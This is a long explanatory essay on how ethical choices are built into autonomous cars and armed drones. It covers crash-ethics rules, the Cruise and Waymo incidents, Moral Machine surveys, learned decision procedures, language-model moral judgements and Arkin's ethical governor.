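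Gerdes and Thornton would have the car swerve. They propose three ranked rules: do not hit a pedestrian or cyclist, do not hit another vehicle unless the first rule requires it, and do not hit anything else unless the first two require it. These rules are easier to program than a harm score because they need only a rough classification of objects. But the rules are the same however many people would be hurt and however badly. Goodall describes a car that is programmed to avoid pedestrians above all else and so, in a two-lane tunnel, swerves into the path of a bus full of passengers.

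Gerdes and Thornton rank some traffic laws lower still, as costs that the planner can trade against other aims. They argue that human drivers already treat these laws that way when they roll through stop signs or cross a double line to pass a double-parked car. In their simulation, a car whose lane is blocked by an obstacle stops and stays there if the lane boundaries are hard constraints, adding to the obstruction for traffic behind it. If crossing the centre line carries only a low cost, the car passes on the left when there is no oncoming traffic.

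Gerdes later helped write a stricter proposal, *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022). It puts the duty of care to each road user first, avoiding harm second and the traffic code third. It would let a car break an explicit traffic rule only to avoid an imminent collision that it cannot avoid lawfully, and only if it doesn't breach its duty to anyone else. This exception follows the necessity defence, under which a court may excuse someone who broke the law to prevent a greater harm.

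An autonomous car may use judgement where the law leaves room for it. If the traffic code allows drivers to cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, the software can treat a double-parked car as an obstruction. But the autonomous car may not exceed a fixed speed limit just to keep up with traffic. One advantage of strict compliance is that lowering a speed limit will actually slow the cars down.

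Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) presents this approach as "essentially solving" the trolley problem. If a pedestrian steps out too late for any careful driver to stop, the approach clearly requires the car to brake and not swerve into someone else. It is less helpful when the car is at fault. If the software notices two people too late and must hit one of them, the car breaches its duty of care either way. D'Amato and colleagues count every collision as harm regardless of severity, so the principles don't favour the less severe collision.

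They also object to RSS, whose following distance is considerably longer than the law requires. A car that must keep large distances from everyone may have to reject a swerve that would have hit nobody.

Legal limits leave many smaller choices open. Goodall cites a 2014 Google patent that describes a driverless car travelling between a large truck and a small car. The driverless car moves slightly toward the small car to protect itself. This is legal and lowers the total risk, but it puts more of that risk on the people in the small car. One driver doing this has little effect, but the effect could be large if every driverless car were programmed to do it.

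### What public bodies require

In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, a car must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. In an unavoidable crash, it may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Its programmers also may not trade off one victim against another, or let people who create traffic risks sacrifice those who are not involved.

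The same rule adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which is hard to reconcile with the ban on offsetting. The commission explained that such programming could be acceptable if it reduced every road user's risk equally. Few planners could meet that condition. In the Munich simulations, a planner that minimised average risk reduced harm to every group compared with the standard planner, by 24 percent for the car's occupants but 80 percent for vulnerable road users. A more realistic condition would be that nobody's risk increases.

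The commission could only advise, but Germany's autonomous driving act, in force since July 2021, made part of its advice binding. Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. When some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what could be harmed and put human life first. When it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not give them different weight based on personal characteristics. Under these rules, the car in Goodall's example should hit the empty vehicle.

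The clause does not include the commission's bans on offsetting victims against one another and sacrificing uninvolved people. By itself, it would allow a planner to steer into one person to save two. Other German law may prohibit this, since the constitutional court ruled in 2006 that the state cannot shoot down a hijacked airliner carrying innocent passengers to save people on the ground.

A harm score that accounts for the frailty of older people uses a personal characteristic, so the ban on such characteristics would presumably stop a German car from using that score to choose whose life to endanger. The car could still give older people more room in ordinary driving, because the ban applies only when danger to somebody's life is unavoidable.

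In September 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission made 20 recommendations, which are also not binding. The group doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It judged the car's behaviour in such a crash acceptable if it results from how the car always distributes risk, provided the aim is to make roads safer and protect different kinds of road user more equally. Geisslinger and colleagues designed the Munich planner to follow these recommendations.

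The EU's binding 2022 type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles is closer to the German statute. It prohibits weighting lives by personal characteristics and prioritizing the protection of occupants over that of people outside the car. A planner that counted only the risk to occupants would break the second rule.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and making roads safer overall. It does not specify how a car should choose between victims. A vehicle counts as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is "acceptably low", so the Act does not require perfect compliance. In June 2025 the government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

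### Does the choice ever arise?

All this would matter less if cars never had to choose whom to harm. David Twohig, an engineer who used to work for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth, according to Caradisiac's August 2026 article *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*. The argument is that a driverless car should, in theory, never be in a situation where it cannot prevent an accident.

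That is too strong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot guarantee that its neighbours won't hit it, and that it can avoid such situations only by staying parked. But a crash that the car cannot prevent need not involve a choice between victims. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that it rarely will. Roughly, a car going too fast to stop will also lack the control to choose whom it hits, and at lower speeds it can stop.

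A rough calculation suggests that Himmelreich is right only at low speeds. Suppose a car can brake or accelerate sideways at 7 m/s² and must move two metres sideways to miss someone. At 10 m/s, it needs about 7 metres to stop and 8 to swerve, so swerving has no advantage. At 20 m/s, it needs 29 metres to stop but only 15 to swerve. If someone appears 20 metres ahead, the car can avoid them only by swerving, and if another person is standing beside them, it has to choose between the two. Response time adds the same distance to both manoeuvres, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Swerving takes less distance than stopping above about 24 mph, so these choices should be rare on slow city streets and more common on faster roads.

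Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends the use of trolley cases even if no car will ever face one, just as the ideal gas law helps to explain how real gases behave although no real gas is ideal. In one of his cases, a motorcyclist skids toward a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let the skid continue, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to hit him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, which suggests that it matters whether a car does harm or merely allows it.

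The comparison with gases makes trolley cases seem more reliable than they are. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law, but nobody can measure how far a moral judgement about a simple case will hold in a complicated one. The motorcyclist case still works as a counterexample, because anyone who agrees that the car may brake has to give up the view that only the amount of harm matters.

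Critics also object that the outcomes in trolley cases are certain, while real driving involves risk. Keeling replies that a planner cannot maximise expected value until someone has decided what is valuable, and that trolley cases help with that decision. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle how to distribute risk. If a car must hit either a cyclist or another person, one of them will be hit whether the car always hits the cyclist or chooses at random. The two policies differ in each person's chance of being hit, which trolley cases leave out because their outcomes are certain.

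*Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that sceptics need to identify a specific difference between trolley cases and crashes, because a thought experiment can be unrealistic and still be useful. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* offers one such difference, which is that a car makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty rather than a single choice between known outcomes. This describes a planner accurately, but even if the planner replans ten times a second, the car will at some point be too close to an obstacle to change which side it passes on.

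Keeling concedes more about programming. Himmelreich objects that trolley cases suit explicit rules, while engineers increasingly rely on neural networks. Keeling accepts this as a decisive objection to algorithms like Leben's, which also require survival probabilities that a car is unlikely to have. He would use trolley cases to inform the car's designers but would not program the verdicts into its software. He may concede too much, since the Munich planner combines a neural network with an explicit formula.

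Himmelreich's last objection is that citizens disagree about morality, so the rule should be a compromise that society can accept. Keeling agrees that the public must accept the rule but argues that acceptance is not enough, since the public might accept an immoral rule. German law supports his point by prohibiting the preference for the young that surveys have found.

### When the programmed response is wrong

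On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order, it then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

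According to the recall report Cruise filed with NHTSA, the car moved because its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and responded as programmed, by pulling out of traffic. It should have stayed still. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. In 2024, the company also admitted that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence the federal investigation.

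Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. The rule failed in this case because the software misclassified the collision and did not check whether anyone was under the car before moving. A planner that weighed risks would probably have done no better, since it too would have missed the person.

A safer fixed rule would be to stay put after any contact with a person until a human operator has checked the scene. But staying put also has drawbacks, especially when many cars do it at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes how Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops, as programmed, and sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before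 proceeding. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, so cars sat blocking intersections. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, and nobody was hurt. Some of them probably could have moved without confirmation, but that mistake is far less serious than the one Cruise's car made by moving when it should have requested confirmation. This is a good reason to prefer a rule that errs toward stopping when a person may be in danger.

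### What crash totals can show

Despite these incidents, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company's analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

Yet that same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

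Injury totals leave out the freeway incidents, and most illegal driving, because nobody was injured. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* recounts that US regulators investigated Waymo after its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, and that the company reportedly traced this to a software problem that could make a car slow or stop and then drive on. A child stepping out from behind the bus would have been in serious danger, but crash totals include such a manoeuvre only if it causes a crash.

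Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between autonomous vehicles and human drivers. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, answers that nobody knows yet. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would lead to about three deaths over the distance Waymo analysed, so one fatal crash more or less would change the result considerably. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are far more common.

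A fall in total injuries can benefit some road users more than others. Suppose human drivers injure 50 car occupants and 50 pedestrians over some distance. A driverless fleet with 82 percent fewer injuries might injure nine of each, or one occupant and 17 pedestrians. Either outcome would make the roads safer overall, which is one of the aims in the British Act, but the second would protect car occupants much more than pedestrians.

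Waymo's figures for separate groups make an outcome that lopsided unlikely. Slotkin reports 93 percent fewer pedestrian injuries and 84 percent fewer cyclist crashes than with human drivers, over an earlier total of more than 220 million miles. Waymo's cars are therefore not protecting their passengers by putting pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk. The German commission's condition would require equal gains, and these are not quite equal, since 16 percent of the human rate remains for cyclists and 7 percent for pedestrians. However, the two figures measure slightly different things, and some of the gap may be chance.

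Even these figures could hide an unfair rule. Goodall imagines software that uses past injury settlements to decide how much room to leave pedestrians in each district. If people in poor areas settled for less because they needed the money, the software would leave them less room. Pedestrian injuries could still fall across the city, and only figures for each district would show that the poor had gained least.

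## Learning the rule from people's judgements

So far, engineers, philosophers and regulators have chosen the injury weights, risk limits and ranked prohibitions. Some researchers would instead collect the public's verdicts on many imagined crashes and have software find the rule that fits those verdicts best.

One argument for learning the rule from people's judgements is practical. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, point out that even if ethicists agreed on a rule, their work would be useless if citizens disliked it so much that they refused to use the cars. The other argument is that nothing better is available, since philosophers have disagreed about moral principles for centuries. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, therefore propose combining people's opinions into a substitute for agreed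 principles. EthicAR, by contrast, learns from traffic data, and its designers wrote the ethical cost themselves.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

In 2015 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys of 1,928 US residents, paying each 25 cents. Most questions were about a car that could sacrifice its own passenger to save people on the road. Ratings and points are out of 100. Their 2016 paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, appears with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*.

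| Survey | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% said it was more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill 10 pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save only one pedestrian |
| 3 | 259 | With a relative on board, the median likelihood of buying was 19 for a car that minimises deaths and 50 for one that protects its passengers |
| 4 | 267 | A car that sacrifices its passenger to save 10 people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
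| 5 | 376 | Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | The median likelihood of buying was 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths and 59 if it did not |

People therefore approved of cars that save the most lives and wanted others to have them, but were reluctant to buy one. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller would solve by imposing one setting on everybody. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that this could backfire, because the setting would save lives only in rare crashes, while anyone it deterred from buying an autonomous car would lose all of the car's safety benefit.

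The researchers expected attitudes to change, and the surveys date from when almost nobody had ridden in a driverless car. Waymo's passengers hail a ride without having to decide whether to buy the car, so the purchase figures may matter less than they once seemed to.

The surveys also show that a rule learned from the public depends largely on which question people are asked, and someone has to choose that question. Software trained on what respondents called moral would sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, whereas software trained on what they said they would buy would be much more protective of the passenger.

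### Forty million decisions

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine website in June 2016. It shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed and asks the user to choose which of two groups will die. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 kinds of character, including babies, doctors, criminals and dogs. A session has 13 such crashes. The software varies nine factors, among them age, sex, social status, the number of victims, whether pedestrians are crossing legally and whether the car has to swerve. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

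They measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. Users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. Since one group or the other had to die, users spared the young about three times in four. The only other preferences this strong were for humans over pets and for larger groups over smaller ones. Users had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, and only a slight preference for pedestrians over passengers. Criminals ranked just below dogs in how likely users were to spare them.

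Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. France belongs to the Southern cluster and Germany to the Western one, so a car that followed local preferences would change its rule when it crossed the border between them.

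Some of the differences between countries seem to reflect social conditions more than moral views. Users in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to save high-status characters, possibly because they were used to seeing rich and poor people treated differently. A rule learned from their answers would extend that unequal treatment to road deaths.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their data. Users chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries, and the outcome of every crash was certain. Users also could not say that a car should ignore age or sex. Someone who believes this must still pick one of the two groups, and can express the belief only through a series of choices that show no pattern by age or sex.

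### From votes to a decision procedure

Awad has said that the experiment's purpose was purely descriptive. But *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that three of the researchers behind it also helped write the proposal for a voting system that would use the answers to make decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues intend the system as a last resort, for when a car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle what to do.

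The system began with 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million users, whom the researchers call voters. It describes each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many girls or elderly men would die, whether the victims are passengers and whether they are crossing legally. For each voter *i*, the software then estimates a list of weights, *β*ᵢ, that best explains that person's choices:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } z) = \Phi\bigl(\beta_i^{\top}(x - z)\bigr)$$

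Here *x* and *z* describe two outcomes, and multiplying a description by the weights gives that outcome's score. The function Φ turns the difference between the scores into the probability that the voter chooses *x*. If the scores are equal, the voter is equally likely to choose either outcome. If *x* scores one point higher, the voter chooses it 84 percent of the time.

A car could not consult 1.3 million models in a fraction of a second, so the researchers average everyone's weights in advance:

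$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

In a crash, the car scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, if the averaged model is right, this outcome would be a winner under a wide range of ordinary voting rules. The car computes each score as a weighted sum, without holding a vote, so the score is a cost function with its sign reversed. Unlike in the hand-tuned planners, the weights come from the public.

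Averaging can also overrule a majority. Suppose two voters score outcome A one point above outcome B, and a third scores it three points below. The first two would each choose A 84 percent of the time and the third almost never would, so a voter picked at random would choose A 56 percent of the time. But B's average score is a third of a point higher, so the car chooses B. The third voter has more influence because the model treats consistent choices as a sign of strong feeling, though someone who always saves the larger group may feel only mildly about it.

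The estimates for individual voters are also unreliable. Each model has 23 weights, but the average voter made only 14 choices, which is too few to determine them all. In a test with simulated voters and only 10 weights, the method produced the right winner 84.3 percent of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4 percent with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people, and they cite later work that improved the models by assuming voters resemble one another.

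On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model picked the same winner as the collection of individual models in 98.2 percent of tests with two options and 95.1 percent with ten, so averaging loses little information. Because these tests only compare models with each other, they don't establish that the winner is morally right, or even that the voters would have chosen it.

The system's 23 numbers also leave out the probability of a collision and the severity of an injury, both of which a planner needs, so the system cannot compare a 10 percent chance of breaking someone's leg with a 1 percent chance of killing someone. Because the score is a simple sum, a child's death must carry the same weight whether or not the child is crossing legally. People may well draw finer distinctions, and the advantage of learning from examples is supposed to be that it captures them.

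### Two raters and 200 crashes

A neural network can represent more complicated preferences. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained one at Stony Brook University using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that AI companies use to make chatbots give answers people like. Their software takes over from a car's ordinary planner only when braking cannot prevent a collision, and then chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

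The team invented 200 collisions and described each with 40 numbers, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in the way of each action. They used 160 of the collisions for training and 40 for testing. Each collision has a "utilitarian" label, which is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, and a "Kantian" label, which is always to stay on course. The utilitarian label is to stay on course in 60 collisions, swerve left in 100 and swerve right in 40.

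Separately, the team showed pairs of responses to two raters from a college population who had not studied ethics, and asked which response was more ethically appropriate. They used the answers to train a reward model, a network that gives each action in each situation a score, *R*. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to the raters' choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

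The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that probability is 73 percent. If the rater prefers B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Repeating this over many pairs produces scores that fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

The last stage uses reinforcement learning to train the policy, the network that chooses the action. The reward is

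$$R_{\text{total}} = 0.3\,R_{\text{base}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}}$$

where *R*_base covers fixed safety requirements and *R*_learned is the reward model's score. After two million training steps, the policy matched the utilitarian label in 42.5 percent of the test cases, or 17 out of 40. A second version, trained without the human feedback, reached a peak of 90.3 percent.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the policy learned this preference accurately. They suggest that human feedback teaches a machine the ethics people live by rather than the ethics philosophers define.

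The results don't support so strong a claim. The 42.5 percent measures agreement with the label, not with the raters, so it can't show that the policy learned what the raters wanted. A program that always swerved left would match half the labels, slightly more than the trained policy did. The policy swerved right but never left. A reluctance to steer into people would explain why it stayed on course, but not why it avoided only the left. The team's own plots suggest that the reward model overfitted, learning accidental features of a small set of answers, which seems at least as likely an explanation.

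The discussion of self-sacrifice is also hard to follow. None of the three actions is defined as sacrificing the passengers, and the utilitarian label counts only pedestrians, so a swerve that killed the passengers and spared every pedestrian would match the label.

The 90.3 percent is not very impressive, because the software receives the number of pedestrians in the way of each action, and a one-line program that picked the smallest number would match the label every time. The figure is also a peak, and no whole number of cases out of 40 gives 90.3 percent, so it may not come from the same test as the 42.5 percent. It does show that the policy network can learn to minimise casualties, so the problem probably lies in the human feedback or in how the team used it.

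The Kantian version learned to stay on course every time, and Mbrice and colleagues rightly treat this only as a check that the training worked. The training label marks staying on course as correct even when swerving would hit nobody, which Kant's ban on using people merely as a means doesn't require.

They also acknowledge that two raters cannot represent people in general. Still, the result is a useful warning that a team can collect preferences, train on them without any obvious fault and end up with a car that never turns left in an emergency. The team would not discover this if it checked only that the reward was rising.

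### Asking language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may pick up people's moral preferences without any survey. Several teams have tested this by giving them Moral Machine cases, partly because carmakers are exploring using such models in driving.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put between 5,000 and 50,000 cases to each of 52 models. The table gives approximate results for two of them on the scale that Awad and colleagues used, where 0 means no preference and 1 means always sparing the first group. A negative number means a preference for the second.

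| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Fit people over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The models usually agreed with people about saving humans and larger groups but differed widely on other choices. Updates could also reverse a preference. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers, at −0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. A carmaker that installed the update would have changed whom its cars protect, perhaps without knowing it.

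Larger models come closer to human answers. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 configurations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, and combined the nine preferences into one distance from the human average. Each tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21 percent. At that rate, a model would have to be about a thousand times larger to halve the distance. Models that reason at length before answering also did better, especially the small ones.

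However, matching the human average is a strange goal for a car. People's score of 0.6 for humans over pets means that they spared the humans about 80 percent of the time, so a car that matched it would kill people to save pets in about a fifth of such cases. A car that always spared the humans would score 1 and count as less human-like, although most people would prefer it.

A model's answers can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier experiment by Takemoto on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. When they relabelled the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always picked (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. They report that small changes in wording could shift some preferences in every model they tested.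 Takemoto's 2026 study used the same prompts for all 75 configurations, so it does not show whether larger models are less sensitive to wording.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that the models it tested often declined to choose at first because of built-in safety mechanisms. Oh and Demberg regard a refusal to choose between deaths as a good answer in principle. That may be true for a chatbot, but a car with failed brakes that declines to choose will keep moving toward whoever is ahead.

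### Does popularity justify a rule?

Even a perfect record of people's preferences would not settle whether cars should act on them. In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019), the philosopher who devised the survival lottery, attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine's researchers: find out what the public prefers, tell buyers that cars programmed this way have the best solutions, treat public agreement as moral licence, and conclude that cars may be programmed to spare or condemn people accordingly. He rejects every step. The third matters most because a majority can agree on something unjust.

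Awad and colleagues write that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy" and that policymakers may have good reason to overrule the preference for children. They add that a government that does so should expect a backlash and be ready to explain itself. Harris's objection applies more directly to the voting system than to their work, because the system would act on the preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues call the system's decisions "credible", but *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that a credible decision need not be ethical.

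Vincent Conitzer and colleagues have suggested, in defence of the voting system, that combining many people's views cancels out their individual moral mistakes. This works for mistakes that point in different directions, but not for a prejudice that most people share. The preference for executives over homeless people, for example, remained in an average over millions of users.

A better defence is that voting can be a fair way to settle a disagreement even if it does not find the right answer. But a fair vote needs a representative electorate, and the Moral Machine's users were people who happened to find the website. Awad and colleagues think they resemble the internet-connected people interested in driverless cars. Old people and homeless people, who do badly under the resulting rule, were probably underrepresented. Democracies also limit what a majority may do to a minority, as German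 law does when it forbids cars to weigh lives by personal characteristics.

Some researchers therefore favour a "hybrid" method, which *Goodness behind a wheel* describes as combining ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. For example, experts could remove the weights on sex and status and keep the weight on the number of lives. This seems sensible, but it gives up the idea that the public supplies the rule, because the experts decide which public preferences count. Experts also influence the result before anyone answers, by choosing what to ask about. The Moral Machine left out race, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* points out that this was an ethical choice.

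The website may also ask the wrong question. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) objects to working out what one driver should do and then making that the rule for every vehicle. Someone who saves a child over an old man is thinking about a single crash. If every car followed the same preference, old people would face more danger on every street for the rest of their lives, and a person who accepts the choice in one crash might well reject it as a rule for every car.

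### Quick answers and everyday driving

Users of the Moral Machine can click through a session without much thought, and critics doubt that such answers predict what people would say after reflection. The website collected some evidence on this by letting users correct a summary of their choices after each session to show how much each factor really mattered to them. Awad and colleagues did not analyse these corrections in their paper.

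Noothigattu and colleagues reply that better-informed voters are possible. Some of them helped to build a similar system for a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom compared up to 100 pairs of options. The resulting models predicted their choices about 90 percent of the time. This shows that people who know a subject can give consistent answers. It's less clear that the method would work for fatal crashes, which almost nobody has experienced.

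Julian De Freitas and colleagues would replace dilemmas about whom to sacrifice with common-sense driving tests, which check whether a car behaves reasonably in ordinary traffic. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom) also argues that such dilemmas miss the ordinary complexity of driving, and that cars should learn to act as a virtuous driver would. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* uses these dilemmas but acknowledges that they exaggerate the choices cars will face. It also raises the questions of how assertively a car should overtake and whether it may speed when a passenger is seriously ill.

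One advantage of driving tests is that people know what good driving looks like. The tests are also closer to the failures that have occurred. A test with a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might have exposed the fault in the Uber car in Tempe, and a test with a person under the car might have exposed the fault in the Cruise car that dragged a woman along the street. Knowing whether the public would rather save doctors than criminals would not have helped in either case.

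Someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable in the tests. Examiners would probably agree that a car must not pass a stopped school bus, but they may disagree about how much room to leave a cyclist when traffic is waiting behind. A car could also shift a little risk from its passengers to the people in the next lane, as in the Google patent that Goodall describes, and still pass every test, because no single manoeuvre would look wrong to an examiner.

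## Drones and programmed restraint in the use of force

Designers of armed drones have less need to survey the public, because states have already written down many of the rules. The law of war protects civilians and hospitals from attack, with narrow exceptions. Its proportionality rule bans attacks when the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. In 2009, Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology turned rules like these into software for a simulated drone, with funding from the US Army.

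### The ethical governor

The software is called an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast. It sits between the program that controls the drone and the hardware that carries out the commands. The control program proposes attacks, and the governor can only approve them, change how the drone carries them out, or cancel them.

The governor first turns sensor data and maps into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the mission area" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then compares these statements with prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's orders, and a single match stops the attack. If nothing matches, it looks for an obligation, an order that requires an attack in this situation. Without one, the drone does not fire, even at a lawful target.

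An attack that passes both checks goes to a search for the way of carrying it out that does the least harm to civilians. The governor then looks up the result in a table:

| Importance of target | No civilian harm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
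| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Put together, an attack *a* on a target of importance *m* goes ahead only if

$$\bigl(\text{no } c \in C_F \text{ applies to } a\bigr)\ \wedge\ \bigl(\text{some } c \in C_O \text{ applies to } a\bigr)\ \wedge\ D(a) \le L(m)$$

Here *C_F* is the list of prohibitions, *C_O* is the list of obligations, *D*(*a*) is the category of expected civilian harm, and *L*(*m*) is the highest category the table allows. The prohibitions are hard constraints, while the table allows more civilian harm for more important targets. For a target rated 5, the table allows any amount of harm, so the proportionality test has no effect, although the law makes no such exception for important targets.

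### Two simulated attacks

The simulated drone flew a set route and could attack enemy soldiers and vehicles inside two zones. The targets had an importance of 2. The designers had the control program propose an attack on every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to restrain.

In one case the drone found enemy fighters attending a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside a permitted zone, but the software classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The prohibition on attacks near cultural property applied, so the governor cancelled the attack and reported which rule it had used. It did this without assessing how many mourners might be civilians. If the group had walked out of the cemetery and down the road, this prohibition would no longer have protected them.

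In the other case an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The mission's orders required attacks on convoys, and no prohibition covered this one. The search rejected every option that would have damaged the hospital, because a prohibition protects hospitals. No such rule protected the flats, but hitting them would have caused more harm than the table allowed. The governor chose an option that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

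The table classes those deaths as "low" harm, which it allows at importance 2 but not at importance 1. If someone had rated the convoy 1, the governor would have had to spare the taxi, which might have been possible, or cancel the attack. The search starts with the most effective weapon, finds the least harmful way to use it, and stops there if the table allows the result, so it did not check whether a weaker weapon would have left the taxi unharmed. It also did not test the option of waiting for the taxi to leave, because it varies the weapon and the aim but not the time. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, so a lawful version would have to compare all the options before consulting the table.

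People had made all the moral judgements in this case before the drone found the convoy. They had ordered attacks on convoys, rated this one and filled in the table, whose values Arkin, Ulam and Duncan call "purely hypothetical". They had also set the boundary between "low" and "medium". If they had ended "low" at two deaths, a taxi with four people inside would have stopped the attack.

The designers also describe accurate target identification as a major assumption of their work. The governor compares the sensors' certainty with a threshold set for each mission, and from then on treats any target that passes as an enemy. Suppose the software is 95 percent certain that ten people in a convoy are enemy soldiers, and that this estimate is accurate. There is a 5 percent chance that all ten are civilians, which adds half a civilian death on average. The table leaves out that half a death, whereas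 a car's planner that multiplies harm scores by probabilities would count it.

### Can software compute proportionality?

Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and many critics conclude that no program can weigh one against the other. The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguishes the easy problem of choosing the means of attack that limits civilian harm from the hard problem of deciding whether the advantage justifies any harm at all. The governor's search deals with the easy problem, and for the hard one the governor relies on an answer that someone stored in its table beforehand.

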